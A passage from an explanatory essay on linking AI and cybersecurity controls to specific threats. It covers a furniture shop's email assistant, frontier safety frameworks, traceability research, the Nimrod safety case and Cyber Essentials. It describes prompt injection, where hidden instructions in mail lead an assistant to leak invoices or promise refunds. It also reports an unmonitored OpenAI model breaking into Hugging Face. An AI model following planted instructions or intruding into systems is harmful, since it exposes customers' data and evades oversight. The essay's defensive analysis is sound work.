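The weak point is the risk, "emergent properties", which describes a general worry about AI without explaining how harm would come about, so nobody can say which step a control changes. A narrower entry would fix this, such as the model misreading an alert and shutting down a healthy server. Requiring a person to approve privileged actions would then address the cause, and the playbook for undoing those actions would limit the damage, but it would still not be obvious which step "AI governance" changes.

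The evidence is better than the risk description. The approval records show that people were approving actions, which supports the second claim. The kill-switch report supports part of the third, since somebody tried the switch, but it doesn't show whether an operator would notice the trouble and use the switch in time.

The team's other published thread concerns weak authentication in the product's interface for operators and programs. The controls are a secure login standard and a mandatory second login factor, and the evidence is exported settings, login records and screenshots. This evidence shows that the controls are switched on, but none of it comes from an attempt to bypass them.

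The engineers found gaps in their reporting process by rehearsing it. They went through the steps of reporting a made-up vulnerability that attackers were supposedly already exploiting, and finished well within the 24 hours the Act allows. But they discovered that only one person had an account on the reporting portal, nobody had written a template for telling customers, and the procedure for legal approval wasn't written down. They fixed all of this within the week.

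These results come from the company that makes the product, and no outside auditor has checked them. Koutidis and colleagues say that matching controls to objectives shows preparedness but doesn't guarantee conformity with the Act.

### Links so broad that they exclude nothing

Some controls seem to help against every risk. Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework, lists 24 controls and the risks each one addresses. For sixteen of them, Google lists particular risks. It maps input filtering to prompt injection alone, and it maps limits on an agent's permissions to three risks, including "rogue actions". For seven others, the entry is "All". These include red teaming (staff attacking their own systems to find weaknesses), incident response, and the publication of internal policies. The entry for the remaining control, policies for users, is "Will vary".

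Coverage is useless if the word "All" is taken literally. An organisation that publishes an internal AI policy then has a control linked to every threat in its register, so its coverage is 100%. If it discovers a new threat, coverage will still be 100%, because the policy is linked to that one too.

ARC's stricter rule requires even a hygiene measure to have an entry in the register, but the rule works only if the entry is specific. "An attacker uses a published flaw in a library we have not updated" is a good reason to install updates. "The system may be insecure" is too vague, because it would justify hiring security guards just as well.

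A simple test catches most links that are too broad. The designer writes one sentence explaining why the control reduces the threat, then replaces the threat with another from the register. If the sentence is still as convincing, it doesn't explain anything specific to the first threat, and the link is too broad. "Internal policies make staff more careful about hidden instructions" would be as convincing with almost any other threat. "The assistant can't open the invoices while it reads a stranger's message" passes the test because it makes no sense as an answer to the unauthorised refund.

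Some controls work against many threats. Switching off the shop's assistant, for example, would stop stolen invoices, misdirected addresses and unauthorised refunds. The test applies to the reason for using a control, so a broad control can pass if there is a good reason for each threat. Switching off the assistant stops the hidden instruction from causing more invoices to be sent, but can't bring back those already sent. It also prevents new refund promises, though the shop may still have to honour the old one. Writing out these reasons takes longer than writing "All", but it lets the shop see what switching off the assistant won't do.

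Red teaming, in which a team attacks its own system, doesn't make any threat less likely unless somebody fixes what the team finds. It therefore belongs inside the table's cells, as evidence that the other controls work. Much of Google's governance group could go there too, because assessing residual risk is a way of checking controls. An organisation could also list such activities separately and leave them out of the coverage figure without losing anything.

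### Conditional links in frontier safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models also plan for threats that their present models can't carry out. They publish these plans as *frontier safety frameworks*, though the names vary. A typical framework names a threat, sets a *capability threshold* (what a model would have to be able to do before the threat became serious) and states which safeguards are required once a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists among the shared elements a commitment to halt development if a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards are in place.

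OpenAI's entries for biological and chemical weapons, slightly shortened, are typical.

| Threshold | Threat | Safeguards due |
|---|---|---|
| High: the model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | More frequent terrorist attacks with known agents | Security at OpenAI's "High" standard, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention | A new agent that could kill millions | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard |

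Requiring a safeguard only when a model could do the relevant harm means that nobody has to build expensive safeguards for models that couldn't. It also lets outsiders hold a company to a promise it made before it came under pressure to release the model.

Such promises become vague in the wording of the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the High standard for misuse requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk" and gives little further detail. The post objects that this would be necessary and sufficient at any level of capability. The phrase also fits every threat, so it fails the replacement test in the same way.

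OpenAI partly addresses this by linking controls to threats one release at a time. Before releasing a model above a threshold, its staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could happen in that release, maps each one to its controls, and details how well the controls work and what risk remains. Doing this for each release is reasonable, because nobody could have known in April 2025 which filters a model would need two years later. But outsiders can't examine the links in advance, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes about them.

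A conditional link also depends on the company noticing when the condition is met. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the unreleased model that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models above a certain capability, which adds about 20% in computation.

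### What became of OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Constantin calls this a rewrite and reports OpenAI's view that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems the company builds. Infosecurity Magazine wrote, more mildly, that OpenAI was looking to "evolve" it.

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, but it does not seem to have done so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designates the model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published four weeks later, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. At the beginning of December 2026 there was no sign of a rewritten framework, so the April 2025 version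 appears to be current.

OpenAI has since changed its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes and monitoring, and a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to outside release. The company judges whether the layers are sufficient together. This changes the third claim in a link, because a single layer no longer has to be sufficient alone. It also makes the claim harder to check, since testing one filter won't show whether the whole set is adequate.

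OpenAI also wants to move towards *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of a system. Engineers already use them in fields such as aviation. A safety case would supply the reasoning that a table of links leaves out. OpenAI calls this move an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a different kind of condition, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed threshold. Altman and Brockman would define the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations.

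This kind of threshold isn't tied to a particular threat. That could be an advantage, because it might trigger a review before anyone has thought of the threat that matters. But a perplexity score doesn't show which safeguard a model needs, so a company would still have to work out the threats before it could prove anything. Pachocki concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

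### Anthropic's looser link

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, in September 2023. The original defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation. In February 2026, version 3.0 departed from that scheme. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how its competitors react.

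The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Its main sections cover recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and Risk Reports, which outside reviewers may examine. The old safety levels appear in an appendix. Since April, according to Anthropic's change log, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, can request an outside review of a Risk Report.

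A Risk Report can link safeguards to threats better than a fixed table of levels can, because its authors know the model and its safeguards. But the public can no longer see beforehand which safeguard will follow from which capability. Under the first version of the policy, outsiders could compare what was promised with what happened, whereas with a Risk Report they mostly have to judge how good the argument is, so the quality of outside review matters a great deal.

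### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, divided into the four equally weighted groups in the table below. Scores ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

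The criteria include a strict version of the conditional link. A company should define the most risk it will accept, then pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. It should show by analysis that meeting the standard keeps risk within that limit, and it should pause if it can't meet the standard.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
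|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that matches the best real company on every point. It would still score only 39% on risk analysis, the group that contains the paired thresholds. Every real company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined tolerance, a company can show that it has a safeguard but has no standard for judging whether it is enough.

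Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four suggested kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that does machine-learning research. It lost marks for phrases that leave it discretion, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Its low total therefore mostly reflects how firmly it has committed itself. Two other assessments, which also count research and other publications, rank it above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues place it one point below.

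The scores have several weaknesses, most of which the assessors admit. They graded documents, so a company with careful staff and a vague framework does badly. They also checked whether a commitment exists but not whether it is any good, so a company could score well for setting a capability threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same people, who deliberately set it at the level of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, so the current version might score differently.

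I would put little weight on the difference between 34% and 33%, and more on the gaps that every company shares, such as those in safeguards against loss of control. Where a link needs a control, most companies offered research directions instead.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice for such models, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. A regulator can therefore ask to see how the company connects threats with safeguards, which had been a voluntary promise.

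OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, shows how one company applies the Code. It is the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the Code and also its framework under a Californian law. OpenAI first identifies the systemic risks and writes *risk scenarios*, which describe how each could come about. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, tests the model against a series of risk tiers, and judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI doesn't release the model until it has added measures that reduce the risk enough.

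The scenarios determine what OpenAI tests, and the tests determine how strong the mitigations have to be. But the mitigations section of the public document gives only the general rule and doesn't pair each scenario with a measure.

The legal framework also covers threats that OpenAI had left out of its own framework. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had decided to handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework because it didn't fit the criteria.

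An outside rule can put a threat on a company's list, but it can't complete the link from that threat to a control. For cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI describes a scale of three tiers, with examples. It has no such scale yet for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It expects to rely on measures such as monitoring after release, which may be the right choice for influence campaigns that unfold over months. But without a threshold, nobody can say how much manipulation the monitoring has to catch.

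OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. The furniture shop could do the same for its one-conversation rule. The rule protects customers' invoices only while they stay out of the conversations, so the first time the manager replies to a customer with last year's invoices attached, the shop should reconsider whether the rule still protects them.

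## What traceability gains, and when it only produces documents

Recording a reason for every control takes time, and keeping those reasons accurate as the system changes takes more time. The furniture shop could run the same controls without recording why it has them. People who favour trace links think the work is worthwhile because the record helps later, when someone has to test a control, remove one, look for gaps, divide a budget or explain the system to an outsider.

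### What a written reason makes easier

If the shop's notes list only a "mail filter", an engineer can check that the filter is running, but she can't decide whether it has passed a test. Once the notes record that the filter is meant to stop planted instructions, she knows which messages to send it and what counts as a failure. But a stated purpose can also narrow the test. She may send fifty planted instructions as plain text and never try one hidden in a photograph. Fifty is also too few, since a filter that misses 6% of such messages would still catch fifty in a row about one time in twenty. She needs to test more kinds of planted instructions and send more messages.

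A record also makes it easier to drop a control once its threat is gone. Without one, controls pile up because nobody wants to risk removing one that matters. But a manager who drops a control may lose a benefit that nobody wrote down. For example, the evening list of sent mail may also have been how she noticed that the assistant had stopped replying to customers. A cautious manager would suspend the list for a month first and see what she missed. That makes sense with or without a record, but the record gives her at least one thing to watch for.

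Listing threats beside controls shows which threats have no control. But a visible gap may embarrass people into adding a token control or deleting the threat. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on hazard registers, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, offers a better option. The log must either recommend further action on a hazard or formally document its acceptance, with a justification. A team that can openly accept a hazard has less reason to invent a control for it. This doesn't help with threats that nobody listed.

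Links can guide spending too. In the invented figures used earlier for the shop, the one-conversation rule prevents $19,000 of expected loss a year and the manager's approval of refunds prevents $2,700. If they cost about the same and the shop can afford only one, it should choose the rule. The percentages behind such figures are guesses, but rough guesses are good enough when one saving is seven times the other. Although nobody can divide the cost of a shared control, such as logging, among the threats it serves, the shop can value logging by estimating how much its total loss would rise without it. More seriously, people with links often don't use them this way. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained that military safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

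When a team writes down why it chose a control, outsiders who took no part in the decision can question the reason. In practice, many outsiders check only that the document exists. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that audits "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground.

Outside reviewers need to know the reason for each link as well as the link itself. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, describes an analysis of the documents that organisations sent to the US Food and Drug Administration to get medical devices approved. All the organisations had tried to follow the agency's guidance on traceability, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, such as missing and redundant links. The analysts also found it very difficult to understand why individual links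 were there. Still, they could find these faults only because the organisations had submitted their links, which a bare list of controls would have left out.

### Evidence from software maintenance

The nearest experimental evidence comes from software engineering, where a trace link usually joins a requirement to the code that fulfils it or the test that checks it. *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, reports a controlled experiment in which 71 people repeated real maintenance tasks on two existing programs, the project scheduler GanttProject and the healthcare system iTrust. The participants did half of the tasks with trace links and half without. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend more on problem-solving than on programming skill. According to itemis, a software vendor, they solved 461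 tasks in total.

*The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation* (Mäder, 2015) reports that people with traceability links worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The 50% is relative, so if people without links got four tasks in ten right, for example, people with links would get six. A likely explanation is that links lead people straight to the relevant code when they are changing an unfamiliar program.

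Engineers who maintain AI systems face tasks similar to the participants', so a similar benefit seems likely. For example, an engineer about to delete the delimiters in GovTech's research agent would have a reason to stop if a link showed her which threat they guard against.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that systems with links suffer less harm. A link between a threat and a control is a prediction about what an attacker or a language model will do, so a false one is harder to spot than a false link between a requirement and code, which a developer can check by reading the code. An engineer who trusts a false link will reach the wrong conclusion faster. The 24% also leaves out the time spent creating the links and keeping them current.

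Rempel and Mäder studied medium-sized and large open-source projects. They scored each component by how far its existing links supported a particular development activity, then compared the scores with the number of defects in each component. Mäder reports that traceability "significantly affects" the defect rate, but "affects" is too strong for an observational study, since a careful team may both keep good links and write better code. Statistical significance also doesn't show how large the difference was. The study is still a useful complement to the experiment, because its defects occurred in real software.

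Both results come from a small group of researchers. Mäder worked on both studies and supervised Rempel's doctoral research. *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?* reports an earlier experiment with 52 people, also by Mäder and Egyed. Many other people study trace links, but mostly to find better ways of making them. *Empirical Studies on Software Traceability*, by Charalampidou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues, surveys 155 empirical studies published up to the end of 2016, and this is their main focus.

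None of these experiments involved AI controls. A direct test would not be expensive. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same agent with the same controls, but give only one group the reasons for the controls. They would then ask everyone to make a change that disables one of the controls, without mentioning that effect, and count how many engineers in each group notice.

### How links go out of date

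The participants in such a test would have fresh links, which many real projects lack. Rempel writes that software teams rarely plan their links and often add them as an afterthought. They also make mistakes when creating links, and many of these go undetected. Even a good set of links gradually goes out of date as the software changes.

Strict rules about documents can also discourage improvements. Rempel describes the "Big Freeze", in which assessing and certifying a product costs so much that its makers struggle to change it afterwards. The same could happen to an AI system. If a company must revise forty links before it tightens one permission, its engineers may leave the permission as it is. A company can reduce this work by recording links only for controls that matter, or by letting engineers tighten a control first and update the record later.

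### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

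The aircraft had a safety case, which military rules had required since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. A project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third phase in 2005, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The manufacturer charged several hundred thousand pounds.

The hot pipe was listed as hazard H73. In the executive summary of his report, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that H73 was both. He also found that BAE gave the misleading impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, then assessed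 the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Other people could have caught the error. The airmen and engineers at the Nimrods' home base knew the aircraft best, but Haddon-Cave says they had no part in the safety case and very few knew it existed. In November 2004, before the ministry's team had finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which he thinks should have been a "wake up call". Army Technology reports that Air Commodore George Baber, who led the ministry's team, told the inquest it had made mistakes in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault.

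This case is worrying for traceability because the record worked as supporters of the method intend. It had an entry for the hazard, marked as unfinished. A visible gap makes no difference unless someone who can act on it reads the entry. The team then closed the gap by changing the rating, much as the furniture shop could raise its coverage by deleting a row.

Haddon-Cave went further and argued that such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. If he is right, an unread safety case can be worse than none, since a team without one might know that nobody had checked.

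Yet he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Nobody can test that claim, but it is plausible, because BAE's staff had already listed the hazard and only had to assess it properly. He recommended that the military keep safety cases but make them shorter, and that its own staff write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

A single accident can't show how often safety cases fail, and investigators look hardest at the ones that did. But others have found similar faults elsewhere. Haddon-Cave cites the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where Lord Cullen heard in 2001 that companies relied on outside consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy regulations. The problem persisted after the Nimrod report. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, says in its *Manual of Air System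 Safety Cases (MASSC)* that safety cases are "all too often" stores of evidence with nothing coherent connecting it to the claim of safety.

### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, objects that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. If a manager asks a team to show that an aircraft is safe, the team will collect reasons why it is. The Nimrod case fits this description, since many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after thirty years of flying.

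The format can strengthen the bias. Many safety engineers diagram their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which puts a claim such as "the system is safe" at the top and the supporting claims and evidence below it. Haddon-Cave warns that the top claim can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also says he has seen such diagrams run to several yards, and cites Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, who points out that nobody can judge an argument by the number of boxes in its diagram.

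Defenders of safety cases reply that reviewers should record their doubts about the argument and pursue them. Kelly likewise wants one person to develop the safety case and another to challenge its assumptions, but he finds that the skills needed to challenge them are too often missing. He and his colleague John McDermid would also change the claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled", and have the safety case list what still needs work. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "Risk Case" for a similar reason.

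The Nimrod case is a test of this reply, because a hazard marked "Open" is a recorded doubt. BAE's staff recommended "further work" on many of these hazards, but nobody did it. Recording doubts therefore helps only if someone has to resolve them before the aircraft flies or the product goes on sale. Appointing an independent reviewer isn't enough either, since QinetiQ held that title and the work still wasn't done.

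Abandoning written arguments wouldn't remove the bias. A team that believes its system is safe will go on believing it, and outsiders will have less to criticise. Leveson's objection is more useful as advice on what to ask. A reviewer can ask how a thief would get the shop's invoices with the one-conversation rule switched on, rather than why the rule protects them. The thief might break into a customer's mailbox and write from there, in a conversation that already contains that customer's invoices. The shop would then know that its original claim was too strong, and that the rule only limits a theft to one customer.

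### When a link changes a decision

The Nimrod failures suggest that each link needs a person responsible for it, a test, a review date, and someone with the authority to reject it, though no experiment has tested these four conditions. The shop's record for its one-conversation rule could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | While answering outside mail, the assistant can open only that conversation, so a hidden instruction can't reach other customers' invoices |
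| Person responsible | The office manager |
| Test | Fifty messages that ask for another customer's invoice in different ways; one success means the rule has failed |
| Review | Every six months, and after any change to the language model or the mail settings |
| Who can reject the link | The shop's proprietor |
| If she rejects it | The assistant writes drafts, and the manager sends them |

The person responsible needs enough time and standing to do the job. The UK Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without adequate supervision, so recording who was responsible would not have been enough. The ministry's *SMP02. Safety Committee* requires the chair of a project's safety committee to be competent in safety and to hold formally delegated responsibility, with a letter defining its scope.

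The shop should choose the pass mark before it runs the test. Otherwise the manager could see one invoice escape in fifty attempts and then decide that 98% is good enough.

A review date catches slow decay, but some changes need review sooner than six months. The 2004 duct rupture, for example, should have reopened H73 at once. Rempel built a prototype that can check a software project's links automatically whenever someone changes the software. Such a tool suits a company with hundreds of links, though people still have to reread the reasons.

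Authority is the hardest condition to meet, because a signature can mean several things. A UK government procedure for safety case reports distinguishes three. Someone who *agrees* a report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. Someone who *endorses* it asserts that it meets policy and good practice. Only the person who *authorises* it allows its release. If a reviewer can only agree or endorse, the project can go ahead despite their objections.

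The shop's owner has this authority, since she can stop the assistant from sending mail that same afternoon. In a large company, the person who can reject a link may be under pressure to release the product, and an outsider can't easily tell whether she would ever reject one. One way to check is to ask which link somebody last rejected and what the company did next. If nobody has ever rejected one, either every control worked the first time or nobody was really deciding whether to accept the links.

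## The case for controls chosen by convention

To keep testing and reviewing its one-conversation rule, the shop needs someone who understands how a hidden instruction works. Many small firms have no such person. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 516 organisations that had never held Cyber Essentials, the official British certificate of basic computer security, and 72% of them used no other security scheme, standard or set of principles. If a firm like that turned down a baseline, it would probably end up with no method at all.

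### What a common list offers

Cyber Essentials requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. The people who chose them started from attacks, although the list looks like pure convention. *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that government investigators had studied break-ins at several large organisations. The intruders were capable but had used fairly ordinary techniques, and one or more of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The investigators then wrote down the threat they wanted to cover, an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. Other bodies suggested many more controls, and the investigators asked whether each would make a tangible difference against that threat. They kept to the original five, partly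 because a longer list would have cost firms more.

A firm that adopts the five controls is therefore using a threat analysis done by someone who had seen many more attacks, and the firm's owner can't make up for that difference by thinking harder. Suppose that one firm in a hundred suffers a certain kind of break-in each year. A single firm would experience it about once a century, while an agency that hears from 40,000 firms would see 400 cases a year.

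Baselines are also cheap. The assessments available before 2014 could be prohibitively expensive, so the basic certificate has a fixed price and relies on a verified self-assessment. In the year to March 2025, the scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 "Plus" certificates, which also require independent testing.

Customers can compare baselines too. A company with forty suppliers can ask them all for the same certificate. It won't read forty threat registers, and if it did, it would struggle to compare them, because two suppliers with quite different controls could both have chosen well. Of the 606 current and former certificate holders in the government's survey, 48% said they spent less time on security checks when a supplier was certified. The drawback is that some firms want the certificate more than the security. 35% of holders said their main reason for first getting certified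 was a requirement in government contracts.

A strict list fits some organisations badly. Large ones sometimes have good reasons for not using one of the five controls. The NCSC has begun to address this with a new route called Pathways, which lets them get a certificate if they show that other technical controls make them equally resilient to a "commodity attack", the threat the five controls were meant to stop. Assessors can judge this only because the scheme's founders recorded that threat.

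### A control whose purpose nobody remembers

Many customary controls have no such record. People who favour baselines see this as a reason for caution, since a control may protect against a threat that everyone has forgotten. The English writer G. K. Chesterton gave the classic version of this argument in 1929. He described a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton would not let him remove it until he could explain why somebody had put it there.

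Suppose the furniture shop's assistant can't send more than thirty emails an hour. A consultant who has since moved abroad set the limit, and nobody knows the reason for it. Every December, the limit delays replies to customers. Under GovTech's rule that each control must map to an entry in the register, the shop has no grounds for keeping it. Should the owner remove it?

She could suspend the limit for a month and see what happens. That works well for a control with frequent benefits, such as the evening list of sent mail, but badly for one that guards against something rare. Suppose the limit matters only when an attacker takes over the assistant and uses it to send thousands of fake invoices, which would happen once in ten years. A given month then has a 99% chance of passing without such an attack, even if the limit is essential. If she began by thinking it 50% likely that the limit had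 this purpose, she should still think it 49.8% likely after a month with no attack.

She would learn more by asking what the limit would stop today. It would restrict the damage from a hijacked assistant, and it would slow an endless exchange between the assistant and a customer's automatic reply. Both threats belong in the register. Once they are listed, the shop can look for a control that suits them better, such as a limit of 200 emails an hour with an alert to the manager, which wouldn't delay the Christmas mail.

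If she can't think of any threat, she has to compare costs. It makes sense to keep the control while

yearly cost of the control < chance that it matters × yearly loss it would then prevent

If the delays cost the shop $600 a year, and the owner sees a 5% chance that the limit prevents an average loss of $20,000 a year, the limit is worth $1,000 and she should keep it. If she puts the chance at 1%, it is worth $200 and she should remove it, preferably in a way she can reverse the same day. These figures are invented, and a real owner would have to guess both the chance and the loss. But the rule still gives sensible results at the extremes, because it lets her keep forgotten controls that cost almost nothing and requires a reason other than age to keep an expensive one.

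Without this last step, Chesterton's argument would protect useless controls forever. For decades, organisations made staff choose new passwords every few months, and many people changed only a digit at the end. The US government's *Digital Identity Guidelines* did not advise against routine changes until 2017. The argument also supports baselines less than it first seems to, because the owner's difficulty comes from a missing record.

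### Checking baselines against known attacks

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, has tested its own baseline of 18 controls, divided into 153 safeguards, against a catalogue of attacks. In Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, CIS says every enterprise should have at least the basic group of these safeguards, called IG1.

The test, called the Community Defense Model, uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking computer systems. CIS picked the five leading types of attack from Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. For each type, it listed the ATT&CK techniques used and looked up which of them its safeguards can mitigate or detect. CIS (2021) gives these results for the basic group.

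| Type of attack | Techniques the basic group defends against |
|---|---|
| Web application hacking | 86% |
| Misuse by insiders | 86% |
| Targeted intrusions | 83% |
| Ransomware | 78% |
| Malware | 77% |

CIS reports that the figure for ransomware rises to 92% with all 153 safeguards, so a firm that stops at the basic group gets most of the coverage. CIS also found that one safeguard, a process for setting up computers securely and keeping them that way, was central to defending against all five types.

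These percentages measure coverage of techniques instead of listed threats. They are more informative than the coverage of a firm's own register, because the firm can't improve them by deleting a row. But they come from CIS's assessment of its own product, and they share the main weakness of register coverage. CIS judged that a safeguard addresses a technique, but did not test this by attacking firms with and without the safeguard.

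How much protection 78% gives depends on the attacker. Ransomware gangs have to complete several steps, and a defender may need to stop only one. If a gang picked four techniques at random, all four would be undefended only about once in 430 attempts (0.22⁴ ≈ 0.0023). But real gangs don't pick at random. The list of safeguards is public, so a gang can look for a series of undefended techniques, and defended techniques sometimes work anyway.

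Researchers at Lancaster University assessed the five British controls in a similar way in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015). They took 200 software flaws from a public list of those found in 2013 and 2014, according to a later paper, *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024). The government's evaluation reports that 99% of the flaws were mitigated with the controls and none without them.

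The sample suited the controls, because updating software promptly is one of the five, and software makers have often released a fix by the time a flaw appears on a public list. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, concludes only that the controls "seem to work well" against the threats they were designed for, which are remote attacks with commodity tools. A hidden instruction in an email is a different sort of threat. It is ordinary text, so it would pass through the shop's firewall and malware scanner, even to a fully updated computer.

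### What the insurance figures show

Insurance claims come closer to measuring harm. The NCSC reports that firms with the Cyber Essentials controls are 92% less likely to claim on cyber insurance than firms without them. According to an earlier figure, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate.

Two firms with the same policy can still differ. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that only about 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. Those few were probably already more careful than the rest. Certificate holders in the government's survey thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway, although the evaluators suspected that they were somewhat overconfident.

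Suppose uncertified firms make 100 claims and the same number of certified firms make 8, which is the 92% difference. If the certified firms were so careful that they would have made only 50 claims without the controls, the controls still prevented 42 of those 50, or 84%. To explain the whole difference, carefulness alone would have to cut claims from 100 to 8. Firms that seek certificates may also keep better backups and hold less data, but an effect that large is unlikely. The controls probably prevent many claims, though fewer than the 92% figure suggests.

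Firms that had little choice about certification make a better test. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get the Plus certificate. Its divisional director of cyber security told the NCSC that incidents had fallen by about 80%. Because the request went to the whole network, differences in how careful firms are should matter less than in the insurance data. But the NCSC's account has no comparison group, and the campaign may have made people more careful in other ways. Asking half of the businesses a year before the rest, and comparing the two halves, would have given much better evidence.

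Opinion surveys add little. Most certificate holders (82%) were confident that the controls protected them, but organisations that had never been certified reported similar confidence in their own security.

The survey included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials. ISO 27001 requires a formal risk assessment, yet 42% of these organisations said they met only some of the five basic controls. A few may have had sound reasons for leaving one out, but most firms probably need prompt updates and limits on who can access what. With only 53 organisations the percentage is rough, but it suggests that firms can go through a risk assessment and still miss basic controls that a short list would have included.

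### Problems that remain after full compliance

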